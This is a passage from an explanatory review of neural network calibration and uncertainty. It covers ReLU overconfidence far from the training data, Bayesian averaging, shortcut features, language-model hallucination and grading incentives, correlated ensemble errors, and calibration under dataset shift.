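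*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes that other studies corroborated some of these findings, but the findings are about the networks of 2017. The incentive toward overconfidence exists for any network that can fit its training set, but how overconfident the network becomes depends on its size, the penalties on its weights and when training stops. We therefore cannot infer a newer architecture's calibration from the older comparisons.

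### Far from the training data

The next mechanism comes from the network's architecture, and there is a proof of it. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Consider all the inputs that switch on the same units. For these inputs, the network does nothing but take weighted sums of weighted sums, so each logit is a linear function of the input $x$ plus a constant:

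$$z_k(x) = v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

Inputs that switch on a different set of units have their own $v_k$ and $a_k$. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is linear inside each one.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region that it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there for good. From then on, the gap between classes $k$ and $l$ is

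$$z_k(\alpha x)-z_l(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x+(a_k-a_l)$$

The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ leads the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for almost every starting point $x$, provided that no two classes have the same $v$ in a region, a condition they consider very weak.

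Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5 times the distance from the origin. As the distance grows from 1 to 10, the confidence rises from 0.62 to 0.993 and the entropy falls from 0.663 to 0.040 nats, even though the network was trained on no data out there that could justify the increase in confidence. Temperature scaling does not help much. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at distance 20 instead of 10.

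The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much scaling was needed, multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a network gave 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when Hein and colleagues forced the values back into it, at least 98.7 per cent of the images still received a confidence above 95 per cent.

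Ordinary, unscaled noise had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.825 on this noise, compared with 0.949 on real test photographs. That is far too high for images that contain no objects, but because it is lower than for real photographs, a confidence threshold can still catch many of the noise images (the AUROC was 0.827).

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise, including noise altered to make the networks as confident as possible. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on plain noise dropped to 0.1, the lowest possible value with ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. On photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes it had not learned, its average confidence was 0.764 before and after. Scaling the noise could still push the confidence to 99.9 per cent, but this required a larger median factor of 45.3.

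#### Does a Bayesian treatment help?

The theorem is about a single network with fixed weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on them, and average the predictions. At a given input, the gap then has a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. For two classes, the averaged confidence is approximately

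$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}s^2}}$$

Far from the data, both $m$ and $s$ grow in proportion to distance. Their growth cancels, so $z$ approaches a constant and the confidence stays below a limit. The limit depends on the spread of the weights. In the table, the mean gap is again 0.5 times the distance.

| Distance | Fixed weights | $s$ equal to the mean gap | $s$ one fifth of the mean gap |
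|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.617 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.986 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.9996 |

With a large spread, the confidence levels off at 0.831, but with a small one it levels off so close to 1 that the limit makes no practical difference.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove the bound for two-class networks and show that a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough. They fit the Gaussian to an already trained network, using the curvature of the loss around its weights. In one test with two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, they multiplied the pixel values of noise images by 100. With the Gaussian, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9 to 50.6 per cent, and the AUROC for telling noise from real photographs rose from 0.11 to 0.995.

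A drawback is that average confidence on ordinary test photographs also fell, from 96.3 to 76.4 per cent. Kristiadi and colleagues had tuned the spread by favouring high entropy on random noise, so scaled noise was a favourable test.

There is no proof for more than two classes, and the experimental results were mixed. On handwritten digits, the last-layer method still gave scaled noise a confidence of 99.9 per cent, although a method that covered every layer and needed more computation lowered it to 55.6 per cent. When a ten-class CIFAR-10 network was tested on photographs of house numbers, the last-layer method raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. The theorem applies to inputs extremely far from the training data, which most unfamiliar photographs are not.

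In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove a related theorem about the uncertainty scores themselves. If one feature of the input grows without limit, and every logit still depends on every feature in the outermost region, then the top probability, the predictive entropy, the mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities all approach fixed values. The theorem applies to ensembles and dropout as well as to single networks.

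Ulmer and Cinà prove that, under one further condition, the fixed value for a single network is complete confidence. For several networks, the fixed value depends on how their predictions divide among the classes. If each of five networks becomes certain of a class, the mutual information stays at zero when all five agree and at 0.673 nats when they split three to two, however much further the input moves.

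Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such scores cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. Convergence alone does not quite establish this, because a score that converges to a high value would still flag the input. The Bayesian confidence above also converges to a constant, yet it detected scaled noise very well in the two-class tests. The theorem does show that the scores level off as the input gets stranger, but it does not guarantee that the final value will be high. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how that value depends on the diversity of the networks, and whether the result extends to the GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU.

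Networks can also be confidently wrong on inputs inside the range of the training data if examples like them were rare. Wasilewski, Paterek and Horodecki (2022), in *Uncertainty of Feed Forward Neural Networks Recognizing Quantum Contextuality*, trained small networks to decide whether a point in a square lay inside a diamond. Training points were a fiftieth as dense in one corner of the square as elsewhere. A standard network gave wrong answers there with low entropy, while a Bayesian network was less confident. On a physics classification task, the two kinds of network had about the same accuracy, but the standard network was almost always certain, even when it was wrong. These results were observed on small problems and have not been proven to hold in general.

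### Shortcuts

If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can lower its loss by recognising grass. A feature like this, which predicts the class in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut. Cross-entropy falls as the gap between the score for "cow" and the other scores widens, whether the network is responding to the cow or to the grass. We would therefore expect the network to label a horse in a meadow "cow" with high confidence.

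Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied how shortcuts affect uncertainty scores. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In some training sets they coloured images red, green or blue according to class, and in others they added a single coloured pixel in a corner. The colour appeared in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of the training images. They trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on uncoloured images of the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes.

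Without a shortcut in training, the networks' uncertainty about the zeros varied widely from image to image. When 95 or 100 per cent of the training images were fully coloured, each network was almost certain of its answer, but the three networks chose different classes. Expected entropy was therefore near zero, and mutual information was near its maximum. Any one of these networks alone would have given a confident answer that could not be right, but their disagreement would have been a clear warning to someone who had all three.

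The networks had come to depend on the colour. The ensemble's accuracy on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9 was 97 per cent after training without colour, 95 per cent when half of the training images had been coloured, and 41 per cent when all of them had, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

It is less clear how common the disagreement was. Wimmer and colleagues plot only the 20 per cent of predictions with the least confidence, where one would expect to find disagreement. When every training image contained the single-pixel shortcut, the networks began to agree again as training continued.

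More importantly, no test image contained the shortcut, so the experiment shows what happens when a familiar cue is missing but provides little evidence about what happens when a cue misleads. If all three networks had learned the same rule about colour and were shown a 2 in blue, the colour of 7 to 9, they would all confidently choose the same wrong class, and there would be no warning. Wimmer and colleagues accept that networks can agree on a shortcut in this way. This is a reasonable inference from how training works, but they did not test it.

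### What training does to language models

Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining uses cross-entropy to fit the model to a very large collection of text. Post-training then adjusts it to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining should leave a model fairly well calibrated. A model might give too much or too little total probability to the texts it rates above a certain probability. If so, multiplying those texts' probabilities by some number slightly different from 1, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the loss. A model whose loss has reached a minimum must therefore have the total about right.

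This looks like the opposite of what happened with the image classifiers, where larger logits always lowered the training loss because the classifiers could fit their training sets perfectly. Kalai and colleagues instead consider the loss over the whole distribution of text, which overconfidence increases. They also check calibration at only one threshold, which is a weaker requirement than an ECE of zero.

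Even a perfectly fitted model would be calibrated to its training text, not to the truth. If 95% of the texts that mention a fact get it wrong in the same way, the loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong version a probability of 0.95. Kalai and colleagues include such errors among the causes of hallucinations, their term for plausible falsehoods. They also say that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

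Rare facts cause a different kind of error. Kalai and colleagues prove that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. But these errors can come with high entropy. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. It stated each one without hedging, but the variation between them would have revealed the errors.

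Post-training could remove that variation. Suppose a model's best estimate is that answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Under cross-entropy, it does best to give A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the model answers A with probability $q$:

$$\text{expected reward}=0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q$$

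This is highest at $q=1$. Always answering A gives an average reward of 0.6, while answering it 60 per cent of the time gives 0.52. The entropy of the answers would fall from 0.673 to zero, although A is no more likely to be right than before. Post-training that also penalises large departures from the pretrained model would stop at a value of $q$ between 0.6 and 1.

There is less evidence about how much this matters in practice. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that fine-tuning often sharpens a model's probabilities, and that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, because raters often prefer them to hedged ones. This is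 plausible, but a before-and-after comparison of one model from 2023 doesn't show that post-training generally has this effect, or how large the effect is in newer models.

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for confident errors on the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and only one could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

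They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 points under the usual grading and −6 points under this one.

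The calculation proves that abstaining is never the best strategy under the usual grading, but whether this grading is why real models keep guessing depends on how strongly test scores shape post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue for this link but do not measure it. A direct test would be to post-train copies of the same model under both grading rules, then compare how often they answer wrongly instead of abstaining and how much their wrong answers vary from sample to sample.

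## Why do ensembles and dropout agree on wrong answers?

An ensemble cannot reveal a confident error that all its members make. How often they make the same error depends on which parts of training differ between members.

A deep ensemble varies the starting weights and the data order, while Monte Carlo dropout varies only which units are switched off. The engineer chooses what fraction of units to switch off, so the spread of the dropout predictions depends partly on that setting and would be zero if no units were switched off.

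The members of an ensemble learn from the same examples and labels, and they have the same architecture, loss function and image preprocessing. If annotators labelled the huskies in the training set "wolf", training pushes every network towards "wolf" for huskies, whatever its starting weights. If preprocessing shrinks every image to 32 by 32 pixels, no member can use details lost in the shrinking. Even language models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text.

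### Independent errors and common causes

Suppose five networks are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on $0.05^5$ of inputs, or about three in ten million.

Errors are not independent if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each of five networks is always right on 90 per cent of inputs and is wrong at random half the time on the other 10 per cent. Each network's error rate is 5 per cent, but all five are wrong together on 0.31 per cent of inputs, ten thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. Adding networks would help, because each new one has an even chance of getting a hard input right. The networks would also usually disagree on hard inputs, which would signal that their answers could be wrong.

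Adding networks to an ensemble does not help if their errors have a common cause. If a labelling mistake leads every network to the wrong answer on 2 per cent of inputs, the ensemble will be wrong on at least those inputs, however many networks it has.

| Cause of the errors | All of 5 networks wrong | All of 10 networks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors on 5% of inputs | 3 in ten million | 1 in ten trillion |
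| Random errors on half of the hardest 10% | 0.31% | 0.01% |
| A flaw shared on 2% of inputs | at least 2% | at least 2% |

Real networks often share errors. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) compared two kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. For the first, they trained networks from different starting weights on the same half of the training images. For the second, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, each on a different half. They chose settings that kept the loss low along the straight line between the two copies' final weights, and used blends from along that line as ensemble members.

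They then took every pair of members and counted how often both were wrong on a test image.

| Network | Members | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Accuracy of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | Different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-22 | Blends from one start | 19.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |
| Fully connected | Different starts | 18.5% | 20.6% | 53.8% |
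| Fully connected | Blends from one start | 24.5% | 16.5% | 52.4% |

When two ResNets trained from different initial weights were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56 per cent of the time. Random choices among the nine wrong classes would have matched only 11 per cent of the time. For the blends, agreement was 81 per cent. A third architecture, VGG-11, gave results close to the ResNet's.

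The networks from different starts agreed on wrong answers less often than the blends did, although they had all learned from the same images. The blends came from two separate halves of the data, but they lay close together by construction, which probably explains much of their agreement. Dropout passes are also variations on a single trained network, so they should share errors more often than the members of a deep ensemble do, but Hepburn and colleagues did not test dropout.

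The figures also leave out confidence, so some of the shared errors may have come with high entropy. Some of the agreement presumably arose because certain images resemble one particular wrong class, as a blurred cat may resemble a dog. In this experiment, the data shift in the title is the difference between two random halves of the training set. The test images were ordinary, so the results do not show whether networks agree on wrong answers more often when the test data change.

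### What the spread of an ensemble estimates

If deep ensembles vary only the random parts of training, their disagreement should measure how much an answer depends on that randomness. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this by also varying the training data. They made several versions of the dataset, each with different random weights on the training examples, and trained a whole ensemble on each version. This reweighting is a form of the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate drawing new data from the same source.

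The mutual information of all these networks splits exactly into two parts. One is the disagreement among networks trained on the same version of the data, which comes from random starting weights and data order. The other is the disagreement that remains between versions after averaging the predictions of the networks trained on each one, which comes from the data.

Jain and Bates measured both parts on CIFAR-10, ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes), 900 images of skin lesions and 120,000 news articles. The part from the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part from training randomness. The mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble, trained on the full dataset, was 83 to 94 per cent as large as the training-randomness part and ranked test inputs in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96).

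Jain and Bates think this explains why deep ensembles work well, because these capture the larger part. They suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. That advice applies to uncertainty that varies between training runs. Reweighting the examples keeps all their labels, so neither part of the mutual information includes mistakes in the labels.

Jain and Bates also prove how the mutual information of a Bayesian model behaves when there are many training examples. With $n$ examples and $K$ classes, it is approximately

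$$I\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for the input, and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance in the model's estimate of $p_k$ due to limited data leaving the weights uncertain. Doubling the data therefore halves the mutual information.

The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities. Under that assumption, the model's error shrinks as data accumulate, so mutual information should fall too. But suppose annotators label a certain breed of dog "cat" 90 per cent of the time. With more data, every network's prediction for that breed approaches 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, because these are the true probabilities of the labels. The mutual information falls towards zero, while the epistemic error, measured against the animal in the photograph, approaches 2.30 nats. Jain and Bates acknowledge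 that the assumption may not hold for deep networks.

### Would more accurate Bayesian sampling help?

A few networks, or a hundred dropout passes, may be a poor sample of the posterior, and a better sample might contain the missing disagreement. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies much more accurate sampling. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior closely but needs so much computation that even small networks took several hours on eight graphics processors.

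On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the Bayesian average of a 20-layer network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian average was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the single network.

In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. A fully connected network multiplies each pixel by weights in its first layer, so the weights for a corner pixel have no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore provide no evidence about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random weights for the corners.

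This is harmless until noise gives the corner pixels a positive value. The random weights then add arbitrary amounts to the units of the first layer. If 100 such pixels take the value 1 and their weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the amount added to each unit has a standard deviation of 1. Conventional training normally includes weight decay, which drives useless weights towards zero, so the corner pixels have little effect on the network's output.

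Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two pixels that are always equal in the training images. Noise tends to break such relations, whereas rotating or shifting a digit is more likely to preserve them. Consistent with this, the Bayesian networks in their tests performed much better under rotation than under noise. On digits with added fog or brightness, one Bayesian network was no more accurate than guessing, while a deep ensemble was right more than 90 per cent of the time. A prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary improved the results but did not remove the problem.

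Deep ensembles and dropout avoid this failure because they are close to conventional training. But the small weights that prevent it also remove a source of disagreement. If every member has near-zero weights for the corners, an unfamiliar object that appears only there cannot change any member's answer, so the ensemble's output gives no sign that the image is unusual. The object would change the Bayesian networks' answers in different ways, since their weights for the corners are random.

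Their disagreement might therefore have flagged many of the errors on noisy images. Izmailov and colleagues report accuracy but not mutual information, so this remains an open question. They do show that a more faithful sample of the posterior can make the averaged answer less accurate.

### Mutual information falls as networks grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) observed that the mutual information of Bayesian networks becomes small as the networks get larger, even with limited training data. They call this a "hole" in epistemic uncertainty and found that it harms the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. One would expect the opposite trend, because a larger network has more weights for the same data to determine, so networks trained on few examples should disagree more as they grow. Fellaji and Pennerath left the explanation to later work.

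Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed an explanation that starts from the fact that group averages vary less than individual predictions. If 60 per cent of the networks a training procedure can produce are certain that a photograph shows a cat, and 40 per cent are certain that it shows a dog, their mutual information is 0.673 nats. If we put these networks into random groups of ten and treat each group's average prediction as that of a single network, most of the averages are fairly close to (0.6, 0.4), so the mutual information between groups is only about 0.053 nats. With groups of 100, it is about 0.005 nats.

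The networks still disagree as much as before, but the averaging hides it. In symbols,

$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between groups}}+I_{\text{within groups}}$$

As the groups grow, the first term on the right approaches zero and the second approaches the whole.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, changing only how they were grouped, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information fell on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had been trained on. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs also fell, but only modestly. Kirsch also found the effect in groups of decision trees.

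He then conjectured that a wide network is itself a kind of ensemble. Each layer adds up signals from many units, and this may average out the units' differences. Two wide networks would then agree with each other, like two large groups in the example above, even though their internal parts do not.

The conjecture fits his results on handwritten digits. He trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks at various widths and tested them on digits and on pictures of clothing, which belong to none of the digit classes. The AUROC in the table measures how well mutual information separates clothing from digits.

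| Width | Mean mutual information, digits | Mean mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8× | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 128× | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Accuracy on the digits stayed between 98 and 99 per cent. From the narrowest networks to the widest, mutual information fell by 76 per cent on digits and 52 per cent on clothing. Because it fell less on clothing, the two kinds of picture became slightly easier to tell apart. But someone who kept an old threshold would not have benefited, because a threshold of 0.15 flags a clothing picture with the narrowest ensemble's average score but not one with the widest ensemble's.

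Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement. He extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network, using masks that each kept a different selection of the weights. He trained the masks to fit the digits while differing from one another as much as possible. The ten networks had nearly as much mutual information as a real ensemble of the same width. This supports the idea that a wide network contains different ways of solving the task. But the masks were trained to differ, so they may have created some of the disagreement instead of uncovering it. Kirsch says the result does not prove his explanation.

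Averaging alone also cannot explain confident agreement. In the example with cats and dogs, the average stays near (0.6, 0.4) and its entropy stays at 0.673 nats, but the uncertainty moves from mutual information to expected entropy. A user might mistake it for ambiguity in the photograph but would still have a warning. Inside a network, however, the averaging happens before the softmax. If the parts of every wide network favour "cat" by an average logit gap of 4.6, every network will give "cat" a probability of 0.99, even if some parts favour "dog". Averaging could therefore hide disagreement inside the networks and make them all confident in the same answer, though Kirsch's experiments do not test this directly.

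### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

Part of the fall has a simpler, arithmetical cause. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ensemble with a fixed number of members cannot produce every combination of expected entropy and mutual information.

With five networks and two classes, an expected entropy of zero means that every network is certain, so their predictions can only split five to none, four to one or three to two. These splits give a mutual information of 0, 0.500 and 0.673 nats. The mutual information can fall between 0 and 0.500 only if at least one network is less than certain, which raises the expected entropy above zero.

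For example, suppose four of five networks are certain of "cat" and the fifth gives probabilities of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". The fifth network's entropy is 0.056 nats, so the expected entropy is a fifth of that, or 0.0112. The averaged prediction is (0.998, 0.002), with an entropy of 0.0144, so the mutual information is 0.0032, or 22 per cent of the total. If the number of networks were unlimited, the same average could come from 0.2 per cent of them being certain of "dog" and the rest certain of "cat". The expected entropy would then be zero and the mutual information would be the full 0.0144.

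The table shows what happens as the last network's probability for "dog" changes.

| Probability of "dog" from the last network | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.0112 | 0.0032 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.0650 | 0.0330 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.1386 | 0.1865 | 57% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5004 | 100% |

These are the largest shares that five networks can reach at each level of total entropy. Christensen and colleagues prove this for two classes. If two networks are both uncertain, shifting a little probability between them can always lower their combined entropy without changing their average. The mutual information is therefore greatest when at most one network is uncertain. For more than two classes, the claim is a conjecture supported by their simulations.

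With five networks and two classes, mutual information is therefore less than half of the total whenever the total is below about 0.26 nats. The more confident the networks are, the smaller its share must be. Larger ensembles loosen this restriction because the unreachable region extends only up to an expected entropy of $\log(2)/N$ for $N$ networks, which is 0.139 nats for five networks and 0.069 for ten.

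Christensen and colleagues compared these limits with the behaviour of four EfficientNet image classifiers, from B0, with 4 million weights, to B6, with 41 million. They used CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, treated three of the ten classes in each dataset as unfamiliar, and obtained several predictions per image with deep ensembles and with dropout. Expected entropy and mutual information both fell as the networks grew. Mutual information fell faster, and made up only about 20 per cent of total entropy for the largest networks. Adding members to the ensemble raised that share.

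The limits help explain why the share falls when networks become more confident, but not why the networks become more confident or whether their confidence is justified. They also apply only to finite ensembles, whereas Kirsch's averaging argument would hold for any number of networks. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the limits as only part of the reason for the fall.

In these experiments, the larger EfficientNets had lower mutual information, but they were more accurate and their mutual information separated unfamiliar classes from familiar ones better. But Kirsch reports that when Fellaji and Pennerath tested fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, detection became much worse as the networks grew. The average score therefore doesn't show how well mutual information ranks inputs, and anyone who replaces a network with a larger one has to measure detection again and choose a new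 threshold.

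## Do confidence and accuracy stay matched when the data change?

Engineers check a network's calibration on a particular set of test images, but the images it receives in use may differ, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or fog settles on a camera. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the usual reference on this problem, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and then damaged the test images. They used 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, each at five intensities, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. The damage doesn't change the object in the picture, so the original labels still apply.

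They compared an ordinary single network with the same network after temperature scaling, with Monte Carlo dropout, with a deep ensemble of ten networks, and with several approximate Bayesian methods. Besides accuracy and ECE they measured the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)^2$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The score is 0 for a certain and correct answer and 2 for a certain and wrong one. Unlike ECE, it needs no bins and gets worse when the network makes more mistakes.

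Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the damage intensified. The table gives the median over the 80 damaged test sets and, for ECE, the upper quartile, which a quarter of the test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median ECE | Upper quartile | Median Brier | ImageNet: median ECE | Upper quartile | Median Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
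| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling helped a good deal when the data were mildly damaged but much less when the damage was severe. Ensembles performed best, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

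A model could have a low ECE and still give poor answers. On ImageNet, dropout had a much lower ECE than the single network but a slightly worse Brier score. The ensemble had a median ECE of 0.032 and a median Brier score of 0.667, compared with a Brier score of 0.999 for giving all 1,000 classes the same probability. The ensemble's confidence roughly matched its accuracy on average, but it was often wrong or unsure.

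In one test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 classes that the classifiers had never seen. Even the best method, the ensemble, was wrong more than 35 per cent of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9. The exact figure depends on how many unseen sequences are in the mix, because any answer about an unseen class is bound to be wrong.

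The ranking of methods was stable, with some exceptions. On handwritten digits that had been rotated or moved sideways, a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference was confidently wrong much less often than the others, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet. On ad-click records with some entries randomly replaced, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the single network's median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble, at 0.100, was no better calibrated than the single network without temperature scaling.

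### Why a temperature may not transfer

Temperature scaling divides the logits by the number $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out examples. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence.

Suppose a two-class network makes 1,000 predictions on familiar data, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 950 are right. After the data change, it makes another 1,000 predictions with the same confidence, but only 700 are right.

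| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Entropy of each prediction | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 300 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average Brier score | 0.095 | 0.545 |

There are now six times as many confident errors, and the entropy has not moved.

On the familiar data the best temperature is 1, because confidence already equals accuracy. To match accuracy on the shifted data, confidence has to fall to 0.70. This requires a temperature of about 3.5, which shrinks the gap between the two logits from 2.94 to 0.85. No one could have chosen 3.5 from the familiar data alone, and using it there would give a confidence of 0.70 to answers that are right 95 per cent of the time.

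*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of pretrained models for Earth observation, shows the same failure in practice. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed one model's ECE under heavy cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last stage of the model with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud while keeping accuracy similar.

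In the example, labelled data from the new conditions would solve the calibration problem by allowing the temperature to be refitted. At a temperature of 3.5, the ECE on the shifted data is zero, but the 300 wrong answers and the 700 right ones all have a confidence of 0.70, so confidence can't be used to tell them apart.

An ECE of zero can hide a shift in the data. If an engineer pools the two sets of 1,000 predictions and fits one temperature to all of them, the temperature is about 1.9 and every prediction gets a confidence of 0.825. The pooled ECE is then zero, although the confidence is 0.125 too low for the familiar data and 0.125 too high for the shifted data. Measuring ECE separately for each hospital, scanner or place would expose this particular mistake, if someone has recorded where each image came from.

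### Realistic shifts

Blurring photographs by computer is a convenient test, but a new scanner or a new group of patients may change images in other ways. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore tested calibration methods on eight tasks where the shifted images came from a different source.

| Dataset | Classes | Familiar images | Shifted images |
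|---|---|---|---|
| Living17, Entity30 | 17 and 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| iCam | 182 | Wildlife cameras in some places | Cameras in other places |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings, sketches |
| CameLyon | 2 | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from two other hospitals, stained differently |
| CXR | 2 | One collection of chest X-rays | Another collection |
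| RETINA | 5 | One collection of retina images | Two others, from different places and equipment |
| EMBED | 4 | Mammograms from one scanner | Mammograms from other scanners |

Several of these shifts change more than how the images look. In the X-ray and retina collections, for instance, the share of patients with the disease also differs.

They trained 420 classifiers. Some started from random weights and used six architectures. The others started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, which they fine-tuned for the task.

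#### Changing the training loss

One way to get better confidence is to change what training rewards. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with four alternatives.

Label smoothing replaces the targets of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest with less extreme values. At the strength used, the targets for two classes are 0.975 and 0.025. The loss is then lowest at a logit gap of about 3.7, so training no longer pushes the gap to grow without limit. Entropy regularisation subtracts a small multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, which rewards less concentrated predictions. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. The last alternative combines label smoothing with entropy regularisation.

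When Roschewitz and colleagues used the networks' raw probabilities on shifted data, the combination did best. For networks trained from scratch, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither ingredient alone was as consistent. The researchers kept the strength of each penalty fixed across the datasets because an engineer would not have the shifted images in advance to tune it on.

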